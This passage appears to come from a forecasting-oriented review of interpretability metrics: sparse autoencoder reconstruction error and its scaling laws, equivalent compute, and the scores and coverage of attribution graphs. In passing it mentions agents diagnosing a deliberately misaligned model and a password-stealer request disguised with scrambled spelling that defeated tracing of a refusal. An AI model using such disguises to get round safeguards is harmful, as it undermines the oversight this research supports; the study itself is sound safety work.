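In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether a reconstruction only needs to be numerically close to the original activation. For each activation, Gurnee measured the distance to its reconstruction, then picked a random point at the same distance from the original. If only the size of the error mattered, inserting the reconstruction or the random point should have disturbed the model about equally.

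Gurnee tested autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens of text. The reconstructions shifted the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. They also raised the loss roughly two to four times as much. The gap appeared at every layer and persisted when Gurnee changed a single token, so errors building up along the text don't fully explain it. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as the random points, while others did far more. For autoencoders on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

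One explanation is that the autoencoders systematically miss directions the model uses. Another is that the random points were too weak a baseline, because networks may tolerate noise in arbitrary directions. Later work supports the second explanation at least in part. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that two follow-up studies compared the reconstructions with a different kind of random change and found that the gap disappeared. So it seems wrong to call autoencoder errors uniquely harmful, but the original result still shows that errors of the same size can do very different amounts of damage.

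A second problem with judging by size comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values that appear in a few entries of the stream on a few tokens, often with little relation to the input. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, one direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of all variation in the activations. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction almost perfectly and get an excellent score while doing badly on everything else. If the direction's share is $w$, then

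$$\text{share missed elsewhere} \approx \frac{\text{share missed overall}}{1-w}.$$

For instance, if $w$ is 99 percent, missing 0.3 percent of the variation overall would mean missing 30 percent of what lies outside the dominant direction. The worst real case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where the autoencoder explained 99.96 percent of the variation but missed 33 percent of what lay outside that direction. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and added it back afterwards, the increase in the models' loss from using the autoencoder fell by up to 44 percent at the same number of active latents.

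Within one family of autoencoders, reconstruction error predicts the added loss more reliably. Gao and colleagues varied the dictionary size while holding the number of active latents fixed, and the added loss followed a clean power law in the squared error. This relationship did not always hold when they changed the number of active latents after training. A forecaster who has only reconstruction errors can use them to estimate the added loss for larger dictionaries of the same design, but not for a different model or method.

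### Running a model on its explanations

The measures so far count all of the autoencoder's latents, including those that nobody can describe. Gao and colleagues judged that many activations of the GPT-4 latents did not yet fit a single clear meaning. Equivalent compute therefore overstates how much of the model anyone understands.

They also tried a stricter test on GPT-2 small. They explained each latent with short text patterns, such as a particular word following another. They then predicted each latent's strength from its patterns alone, rebuilt the activation from the predictions, and measured the loss. The result was better than explaining only the statistics of adjacent tokens would give, and it improved with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents. That is a weak baseline, although the patterns were deliberately crude and could not have captured anything subtle.

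Explanations in ordinary language have not done better. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) used an automated system to write an explanation for each latent in a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates what one MLP computes. A language model then read the explanations and the surrounding text and predicted how active each latent would be. Replacing the real values with these predictions raised the loss about as much as setting the transcoder's whole output to zero, so the explanations recovered roughly none of the loss. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream gave similar results. Such explanations often look convincing to a person who checks a few examples, but they may do poorly here partly because the predictions have to be right about when a latent is inactive, which is nearly always, as well as when it is active.

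### How much knowledge goes missing with the loss

Greenblatt has argued that explaining half of a model's loss can mean explaining far less than half of what it learned. Greenblatt's example was a well-known study of curve-detecting neurons in an image model, which explained about 50 percent of the loss. Greenblatt guessed that this covered well under 10 percent of what that part of the network had learned, because early training lowers the loss quickly, while later training adds a great deal of knowledge but lowers the loss only slightly.

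The curve with no floor and an exponent of 0.05 shows roughly how strong the effect could be in a language model. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 and guessing from word frequencies gives a loss of 7.

| Share of the gap recovered | Loss | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.50 | one part in 11 million |
| 90% | 2.50 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 2.05 | 61% |
| 99.8% | 2.01 | 90% |

The top row extrapolates the curve far beyond the range where it could be reliable. The bottom row is more useful. Greenblatt's standard for very ambitious success is an explanation good enough to build an AI that performs as if it had received 90 percent of the original's training compute. In this example, meeting that standard would require recovering 99.8 percent of the gap.

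Several people objected to equivalent compute when Bushnaq and others promoted it in 2024. Measuring it takes a lot of resources because it requires information about smaller or less trained models as well as the one being studied. Supporters replied that smaller models need comparatively few resources and that many model families already include them. Neel Nanda agreed that using autoencoders greatly reduces effective compute, but found it hard to establish the right scaling curve and usually reported the plain rise in loss. Nanda guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite this reduction, and preferred to judge them by how much they help with practical tasks.

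Equivalent compute can also mislead because a strong model with an autoencoder inserted behaves differently from a smaller model with the same loss. It may still predict rare facts correctly that no small model could, while making mistakes on easy words that no small model would make. If part of the added loss comes from a crude swap, 10 percent equivalent compute doesn't imply that 90 percent of the model's knowledge is missing from the dictionary. Equivalent compute is also based on average loss, which hardly changes when something rare is missing.

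A forecaster also needs to know whether interpretability methods can recover the last percent. In the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, wrote that existing methods don't recover 99 percent even for single pieces of behaviour unless the explanation grows to include a large fraction of the model. Shah suspected that this reflects real messiness in the networks, which better methods would not remove. John Wentworth, who had called for researchers to keep working on the unexplained remainder until they reached 99 percent, expected that the shortfall instead came from primitive methods. Sam Marks thought most interpretability researchers weren't relying on explaining nearly everything. Greenblatt worried that if researchers stop short, a decomposition can look good while the part it leaves out could contain almost anything.

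Goodfire's 2026 result shows the same trade-off between brevity and accuracy that Shah described. The replacement recovers 82 percent of the compute when it keeps every piece and about 10 percent when it keeps only the needed ones. This result doesn't settle the disagreement, because the method has had little time to improve. If Shah is right, more work on the same kind of explanation will stop helping well before the replacement matches the original.

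## Extending the reconstruction curve to larger dictionaries

One way to find out whether an explanation method will stop improving is to train autoencoders of many sizes and watch how their errors fall. Researchers then fit a scaling law, a short formula that usually has the form

$$\text{error} = \text{floor} + a \times \text{size}^{-b}.$$

The error is the fraction of variance unexplained, the share of the variation in a layer's activations that the reconstruction misses. The term with the exponent is the reducible error, which shrinks as the autoencoder grows. The floor is the error that would remain however large the autoencoder became, if the formula kept holding.

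### The curve for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-known law of this kind to autoencoders for GPT-4:

$$\text{error} = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}.$$

$C$ is the compute used to train the autoencoder, as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. The marks on the paper's compute axis run from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth, so the last two rows below are far outside the fitted range. For illustration, the right-hand column shows a power law with no floor that matches the fitted curve at the first and third rows.

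| Autoencoder's compute, relative to GPT-4's | Error on the fitted curve | Error with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.409 | 0.409 |
| One ten-millionth | 0.307 | 0.312 |
| One hundred-thousandth | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| Equal | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| A million times as much | 0.108 | 0.053 |

Halving the reducible part takes $2^{1/0.084}$, or about 3,800, times as much compute. At a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the reducible part is 0.147. Halving it would take about 4 percent of GPT-4's compute, and halving it again would take about 150 times GPT-4's compute. An autoencoder that used as much compute as GPT-4 would still fail to reconstruct 14.6 percent of the variation at a single layer.

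The two columns differ by at most 2 percent between a billionth and a hundred-thousandth. Gao and colleagues found that including a floor made their fits substantially better, so the bend in the data seems to be real. The long-run prediction depends heavily on this bend, but the bend is slight and the smallest autoencoders were off the trend.

Gao and colleagues had their own doubts about this curve and called the approach "arguably unprincipled". A larger dictionary has more latents to choose from, so it can reach a lower error without its latents being any better as explanations. They therefore also trained autoencoders until the error stopped falling, and fitted a law that depends on the number of latents and on how many are active for each token. Their constants give these values:

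| Active latents per token | Exponent | Growth in latents that halves the reducible part | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 71-fold | 0.199 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 23-fold | 0.177 |

Using more active latents per token makes reconstruction error fall faster as the dictionary grows and level off at a lower value, but it also lengthens each token's explanation. Reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents is close to the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

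These floors are about twice the 0.09 in the compute law, which is odd because an autoencoder that trains until it stops improving should do at least as well as one with a limited compute budget. The second law would give a floor of 0.09 only with about 360,000 active latents, far more than the small numbers it applies to. The same paper therefore supports ceilings of both 91 percent and about 82 percent of the variation, and a forecaster can't treat either as a measured constant.

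Larger dictionaries also need more training text. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Ten times as many latents therefore need about 4.5 times as many tokens and about 45 times the compute. Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their dictionary of 16 million latents to convergence. They found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents for the same error and had a worse exponent, so a curve fitted to one model probably underestimates how many latents a larger model needs.

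### A curve for one layer of Gemma

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with about 9 billion parameters. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, and chose those with about 60 active latents per token. The fitted law is

$$\text{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317},$$

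where FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained and $W$ is the number of latents.

| Latents | Reducible part | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.070 | 0.256 |
| 1 million | 0.034 | 0.220 |
| 10 million | 0.016 | 0.202 |
| 100 million | 0.008 | 0.194 |

The largest dictionary in the collection has about a million latents, so the last two rows are extrapolations. With this exponent, nine times as many latents would halve the reducible part of the error. But the floor already makes up 85 percent of the error at a million latents, so making the dictionary a hundred times larger would lower the total by only 12 percent.

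### What the dictionary misses

Engels and colleagues then examined the errors, meaning each activation minus its reconstruction. They tried to predict each error from the original activation using a single fixed matrix, which they fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on 97,000 others.

Suppose the model has a feature for legal language and the dictionary has no latent for it. Whenever the feature is active, the error contains a component in the feature's direction. The activation contains the same component, so a matrix applied to the activation can extract it. Errors from missing features should therefore be largely predictable from the activation.

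The matrix predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the errors, depending on the autoencoder. A weighted sum of the activation's entries predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the error's squared length. The tokens with large errors were also mostly the same for larger and smaller dictionaries.

This led Engels and colleagues to split the remainder into three parts. Absent features are the predictable error that shrinks as the dictionary grows. Linear error is also predictable, but they extrapolated that it would remain however large the dictionary became. Nonlinear error is the part the matrix can't predict. At layer 20 it stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, and they assumed this would continue.

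For a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error were about equal. The fitted curve gives a total error of 0.31 at that size, so the nonlinear error would be about 0.16. By this rough calculation, nonlinear error makes up most of the 0.186 floor. At some other layers, nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionary size increased, though those layers had few autoencoders to compare.

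Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear part of the error affects the model or is harmless noise. They added each part of the error back into the model alongside the reconstruction. Both parts restored some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part does affect the model. They also trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error did modestly worse: it missed 59 percent of the variation, against 54 percent for linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable.

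Their tentative explanation is that the autoencoder itself creates much of the nonlinear error by getting the strengths and directions of its latents slightly wrong. In a test with artificial activations, adding noise to the autoencoder's output raised the estimate of this error much as expected (correlation 0.90). However, a similar test that built activations out of random vectors didn't work.

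If misjudged strengths caused all of the error, choosing them better should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the same dictionary but used a slower search for the best latents and strengths. The total error fell by 3 to 5 percent, and the nonlinear part hardly changed. This seems to rule out better selection, the easiest fix.

### Why some layers have higher floors

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 autoencoders from the same collection. Most layers had only two dictionary sizes in common, too few to identify a floor, so the team fitted those layers with a curve that has no floor. At six layers with more sizes, they could also fit a floor.

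With 50 active latents, the exponent in Gemma started high at the input, dropped in the middle layers, peaked about five-sixths of the way through the network, and was low again in the final layers. Gao and colleagues studied GPT-4 at five-sixths of its depth, and their exponent of 0.181 is within about 0.03 of Gemma's peak. If GPT-4 is like Gemma in this respect, the best-known curve comes from a layer where reconstruction error falls unusually fast as the dictionary grows, and it would fall more slowly in most other layers.

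Leaving out the floor lowers the fitted exponent and makes it vary more between layers. At the three layers of the 2B model where Zaher and colleagues could compare both fits, the exponent ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor and from 0.38 to 0.40 with one. Some layers seemed to improve slowly mostly because their floor was higher.

They attribute this to the shape of the activations. A layer's activations can be pictured as points on a surface. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions along it, which is about 15 to 26 at the six layers. Its curvature is how sharply it bends. An autoencoder adds up a few vectors, so near any point it can match a flat patch of the surface but not the bend. For example, a line tangent to a circle of radius 1 is 0.005 away from the circle at a distance of 0.1 from the point of contact, and 0.02 away at a distance of 0.2.

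A circle is easy to reconstruct because it lies in a plane, and two vectors can reach any point in a plane. A surface with 20 dimensions can bend in up to 210 further directions. Matching both the surface and its bends near one point could take 230 vectors, but an autoencoder with 50 active latents can combine only 50.

The evidence for this account is fairly good. Curvature alone explained 93 percent of the variation in the exponent between layers of the 9B model, and 98 percent in the 2B model. When Zaher and colleagues left blocks of neighbouring layers out of the fit, geometry predicted those layers' exponents better than any formula based on depth alone. At the six layers with fitted floors, the floors ranked in the same order as curvature within each model.

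But intrinsic dimension ranked in that order too, so its effect can't be separated from curvature's using the real layers alone. Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces on which dimension and curvature varied independently, and trained autoencoders on each. Among all but the lowest-dimensional surfaces, dimension alone explained 82 percent of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature alone explained 9 percent. Curvature explained 51 percent of the variation in the error left at the largest dictionary size, and dimension explained 23 percent. The autoencoders reconstructed perfectly flat surfaces almost without error.

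Gao and colleagues had proposed a different cause, that some of the activation has little structure or is noise. They trained autoencoders on random noise and got an exponent of about 0.04, compared with 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. With an exponent of 0.04, halving the error takes about 34 million times as many latents. Noise and curvature could both contribute.

Part of the Gemma floor may also be due to unfinished training. The dictionaries with a million latents were trained on 16 billion tokens, but needed about 60 billion, according to an estimate by Zaher and colleagues based on the growth rate Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4. If so, the largest dictionaries are worse than they would be with enough training, and the curve flattens too early. The curve of Engels and colleagues has the same weakness because it comes from the same collection.

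The floor also cannot be an absolute limit. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary with a latent for every possible direction would reconstruct any activation perfectly using one latent at a time. It would also explain nothing, since it would only be a list of activations. On a surface with 20 dimensions, halving the distance from a typical activation to the nearest entry would take about $2^{20}$, or a million, times as many entries. The floor is therefore better understood as the level where the curve becomes nearly flat at any feasible dictionary size, and a dictionary big enough to get past it through size alone might not count as understanding.

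### Dictionary size is not a date

None of these curves has time on its horizontal axis, so a forecaster who wants a date must also forecast how fast dictionaries will grow, which the scaling law does not predict. Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary in 2023 had 131,072 latents. In 2024 Anthropic trained one with 34 million, about 260 times as many, although only 12 million of them were active often enough to count as alive. This growth came from a decision to spend more on a promising method, which the company could reverse.

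Suppose that layer 20 of Gemma now has a dictionary of a million latents and that the fitted law is exactly right.

| Required error | Latents needed | Time if size grows tenfold every year | Time if size grows tenfold every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16 million | 1.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.19 | 850 million | 2.9 years | 8.8 years |
| 0.18 | No number is enough | Never | Never |

The dates vary by a factor of three depending on the growth rate. If the required error is lowered from 0.19 to 0.18, the extrapolated curve never reaches it. The floor is uncertain by much more than 0.01, so a date that depends on getting this close to it is of very little use.

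### What new methods do to the curve

One method's floor may not apply to another, and even a small design change can alter the curve. At 128 active latents, the TopK autoencoders of Gao and colleagues improved faster with size than the older design, so a forecast from the older design's curve would have been too pessimistic. That curve also gave no way to predict when someone would try TopK.

Larger changes of method often change what the error measures. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so its error includes failures to imitate the layer's computation as well as failures to represent the output. That error doesn't belong on the same curve as an autoencoder's. Researchers use transcoders because they show how features cause one another, even if the error is no lower.

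Goodfire's parameter decomposition method splits a model's weights instead of its activations, so it doesn't have to reconstruct a curved surface from a few directions. Its difficulty is how many weight components each token needs. Goodfire's main results are for one small model, so they don't provide a curve to extrapolate to larger ones.

Natural language autoencoders replace the dictionary with ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other is trained to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both are first trained on summaries written by another model, and reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that lead to accurate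 reconstructions.

After the practice stage, the reconstructions typically explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance. The finished versions reached 60 to 80 percent, leaving an error of 0.2 to 0.4. The Gemma curve gives an error of 0.22 for a dictionary of a million latents. The comparison is loose because the models and layers differ, but someone who followed only reconstruction error would probably have recorded no progress in May 2026. Yet people can read these explanations directly, unlike a list of 60 latent strengths.

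The descriptions seem to convey information through their meaning rather than a hidden code, since paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly. But they often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text didn't include. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved, so a better score did not make individual claims more reliable.

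The method was still useful in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents with natural language autoencoders could find the root cause without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. This is evidence that the method can help detect problems, but it is weaker evidence of progress toward a correct causal account, because the descriptions are written by a language model that nobody fully understands. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the method a black box and note that it can't reveal the algorithms a model implements.

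Its scaling curve is also hard to extend. The variance explained grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. It can't exceed 100 percent, so the curve must eventually bend, and the published range of 60 to 80 percent doesn't show where.

A forecaster could try to allow for future methods by counting how often new ones have appeared since 2023, but the count would not give the size of the next improvement. Past improvements are also hard to compare because they are measured in different units, variance for the autoencoders and loss for parameter decomposition. Inserting every method's reconstructions into the same model and measuring the loss would at least put the improvements on one scale.

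## Measuring how many behaviours attribution graphs explain

A low reconstruction error means that a dictionary approximates a layer well, but it doesn't show how the model got from a particular question to its answer. Researchers study that with attribution graphs, which trace cause and effect between features on a single prompt. The share of prompts that these graphs explain satisfactorily seems closer to what people mean by understanding than any measure of loss. In March 2025, Anthropic put that share at about a quarter for one of its models. Whether this number is useful for forecasting depends on how the graphs work and how Anthropic arrived at it.

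### How researchers build a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the recipe at Anthropic, using a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP, and researchers in this line of work call the entries in its dictionary features. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer, but it can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $l$ is

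$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k \to l} a^k,$$

where $a^k$ lists the strengths of the features that read from layer $k$, and $W^{k \to l}$ is the matrix through which they write to layer $l$.

This design makes the graphs shorter. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only features from the first layer. But the graph no longer shows the amplification, even if the model really works that way.

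The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest one for Haiku, the stronger model, had 30 million features, with 235 active, and an error of 21.7 percent. Haiku's transcoder therefore had nearly twice the error despite having three times as many features.

Ameisen and colleagues then build the replacement model by swapping in the transcoder's predictions for all the MLPs at once. It keeps the original attention layers, and the errors build up from layer to layer. For the small 18-layer model (not Haiku), the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the test prompts. They limited this test to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

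A model that gives a different answer from the original half the time doesn't represent it reliably, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original, record the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and add that error back as a constant. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own. The researchers also freeze the attention weights at their values from the original run. These changes guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.

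Freezing attention also makes the direct effect of one feature on another equal to the first feature's strength times a constant. If the first feature has a strength of 5 and the constant is 0.4, the edge between the two features has a weight of 2. Adding up the weights of all the edges into a feature gives the total input that determines how strongly it activates.

Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues delete the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, which typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. They then group similar features by hand and test the resulting explanation on the original model.

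One of their tests used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate step. However, such experiments often require pushing features to a negative multiple of their normal strength, because setting them to zero changes too little. The researchers suspect this is because their experiments capture the mechanisms incompletely.

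### Two scores for one graph

Ameisen and colleagues score graphs by how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. They first drop the signs of the edges and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths between them. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence between every pair of nodes is

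$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, averaged across nodes with more weight on those that influence the output more.

Here is a simplified version of the Dallas graph, with invented numbers. It has six nodes: the token "Dallas", three features, the output, and one error node that feeds into every feature and the output.

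| Node | Input from the previous node | Input from the error node | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 90% | 10% | 0.45 |
| "Texas" feature | 80% | 20% | 0.56 |
| "Say Austin" feature | 70% | 30% | 0.80 |
| Output "Austin" | 80% | 20% | 1 |

Only one path runs from the token to the output, so the replacement score is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.8$, or 40 percent. The completeness score is the average of the second column, weighted by the last one:

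$$\frac{0.45 \times 90 + 0.56 \times 80 + 0.80 \times 70 + 1 \times 80}{0.45 + 0.56 + 0.80 + 1} \approx 79 \text{ percent}.$$

The scores differ because completeness measures each step separately, while the replacement score compounds the losses along the whole path. If every step gets 80 percent of its input from known sources, completeness is 80 percent however long the path is, but the replacement score is 64 percent for a two-step path and 11 percent for a ten-step path. A forecaster who tracks completeness could therefore think the work is nearly done when most of a long computation still can't be traced to the prompt.

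Real graphs follow the same pattern. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while ordinary transcoders had 0.78 and 0.37. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40. Both results are close to the measured replacement scores, so shorter paths seem to account for most of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage.

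Other groups can now reach higher scores on small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a public software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. These results don't establish a trend, because the models and prompts differ from Anthropic's.

Like the loss measures, both scores count every feature, including those that no one can describe. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses stricter versions from the website Neuronpedia, which count only features that a person or an automated procedure has placed in a group. Deleting minor nodes makes a graph easier to read but also lowers the scores, because the deleted nodes then count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 87 percent for a graph with 236 nodes,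 70 percent with 55 nodes, and 58 percent with 27.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the original model uses the mechanism shown in the graph, either. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time in the original model and found a correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the graph's predictions. When they disturbed the repaired and original models in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged substantially after several layers. Agreement was slightly worse for the largest dictionaries, even though larger dictionaries had better replacement and completeness scores.

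### What Anthropic's quarter referred to

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Haiku. They reported that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but said this share was hard to quantify precisely.

In one success, the researchers asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So the model had chosen a likely rhyme in advance and written toward it. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not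 have planned.

Even where the method succeeded, Lindsey and colleagues thought they had found only a small fraction of the mechanism. The published diagrams leave out much of what the graphs contain, including features with obvious functions, such as indicating that a prompt is about numbers. The researchers describe their examples as a sample biased by what their tools could detect, and they list the kinds of cases in which the method fails.

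| Kind of case | Why the graph gives little insight |
|---|---|
| Reasoning spread over sentences or paragraphs | Each graph covers one output token, and no single token is the crucial one |
| Prompts longer than about 100 tokens | The software couldn't handle them, and the graphs would be harder to read |
| Many internal steps | Tracing loses information at every step |
| Obscure names or disguised wording | The dictionary lacks the features, so error nodes dominate |
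| Explaining why the model did *not* do something | The graph contains only active features |
| Answers copied from earlier in the prompt | The graph shows only an edge from the earlier word |

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused it, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This gap is a problem for using interpretability for safety, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often disguise their requests.

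Frozen attention caused other failures. Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, and the graph showed that it had taken the letter "B" from the list of options, but not how it knew that option B, 1945, was correct. The researchers found the same problem with the "Mr Dursley" type of pattern. After a text that mentions Aunt Sally, Haiku completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph only connects the two Sallys. Interpretability researchers had explained this mechanism in tiny models in 2021, so in this case the newer method gave a worse explanation. Such a graph could still get an excellent replacement score, because the scores are calculated with attention held fixed.

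### Why a quarter is hard to compare with anything

Coverage depends heavily on which prompts researchers choose. Suppose that graphs explain 50 percent of short factual prompts and 2 percent of long ones. Coverage is 26 percent if researchers test equal numbers of each, but only 4.4 percent if 95 percent of the prompts are long, as they might be in real use. The actual limit on prompt length, about 100 tokens, excluded most of what people ask coding agents to do.

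A random sample would fix this problem but introduce a sampling error. If Anthropic had drawn 100 prompts at random and explained 25 of them, the usual 95 percent margin would have been

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{100}} \approx 0.085,$$

or 8.5 percentage points either way. The true share could then plausibly be anywhere from 16.5 to 33.5 percent.

A later result of 35 percent would lie just outside this range, which makes it look like a clear improvement. But if it also came from 100 random prompts, it would have its own sampling error. The margin on the difference between the two results is

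$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{100} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{100}} \approx 0.126.$$

The measured rise of 10 points is smaller than the 12.6-point margin of error, so there may have been no rise. Each survey would need about 330 prompts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise from 25 to 35 percent.

Testing the old and new methods on the same prompts would take less work. Suppose the new method explains all 25 of the prompts that the old one explained, plus 10 more. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would happen by chance only about once in 500 tries. The prompts would have to be kept from the people developing the new method, who might otherwise tune it to them.

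None of these calculations can correct for the informal standard used to judge whether a graph explains a behaviour. Researchers who have seen better graphs may become harder to satisfy, so reported coverage could stay flat while the tools improve. Coverage could also rise because a team under pressure to show results accepts weaker explanations. A written standard would help. It could require, for instance, that someone reading the graph correctly predict the effects of three interventions before anyone runs them. It would also help to have people rate graphs without knowing which method produced them.

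Nobody seems to have published a second estimate, for Haiku or any other model. The time required is probably not the reason. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture usually becomes clear within one or two hours. Examining 100 prompts would therefore take roughly 100 to 200 hours, plus time for follow-up experiments. A forecaster who wants to fit a curve to coverage has only one data point, with no known margin of error.

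### Adding attention to the graphs

Coverage has probably risen since March 2025, because later methods can explain some of the prompts that could not be explained with the original graphs. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, addressed the problem of frozen attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025).

Before the softmax function turns them into weights, an attention head's scores come from a simple formula. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the current token and $x_k$ is the stream at an earlier one, the score for attending to the earlier token is $x_q^\top W x_k$, where $W$ is a fixed matrix for that head. A sparse autoencoder can rewrite each stream as a sum of latents. With strengths $f_i$ and directions $d_i$ at the current token, and $g_j$ and $e_j$ at the earlier one, the score becomes

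$$\sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j\, (d_i^\top W e_j),$$

plus terms for the offsets and the reconstruction errors. Each term shows how much one pair of latents contributed to the score. With 100 active latents at each token there are 10,000 pairs, but researchers can sort them by size and read the largest.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads matter for a given edge in the graph. In the original graphs, an edge could pass through heads in many layers, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the steps through the MLPs are then no longer linear, which may make an explanation less likely to hold on other prompts. Scores for the new graphs also wouldn't be directly comparable with those for the old ones.

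The method filled in the missing part of several failed cases. For Aunt Sally, one group of heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from those heads' input, Haiku stopped answering "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names instead. This required intervening on 3 to 10 percent of the heads, apparently because other heads take over when some stop working.

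In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to an option partly because a "correct answer" feature was active on it. The researchers could test whether that feature controlled the choice by moving it to a wrong option. The method still has trouble explaining why a head *didn't* attend somewhere else, which can matter because tokens compete for attention. Kamath and colleagues present case studies and don't estimate how many more prompts they can now explain.

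### Circuits made of neurons

All of these graphs rely on a trained dictionary and inherit its errors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a dictionary by tracing circuits through the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. A circuit here is a small set of units that together produce a behaviour.

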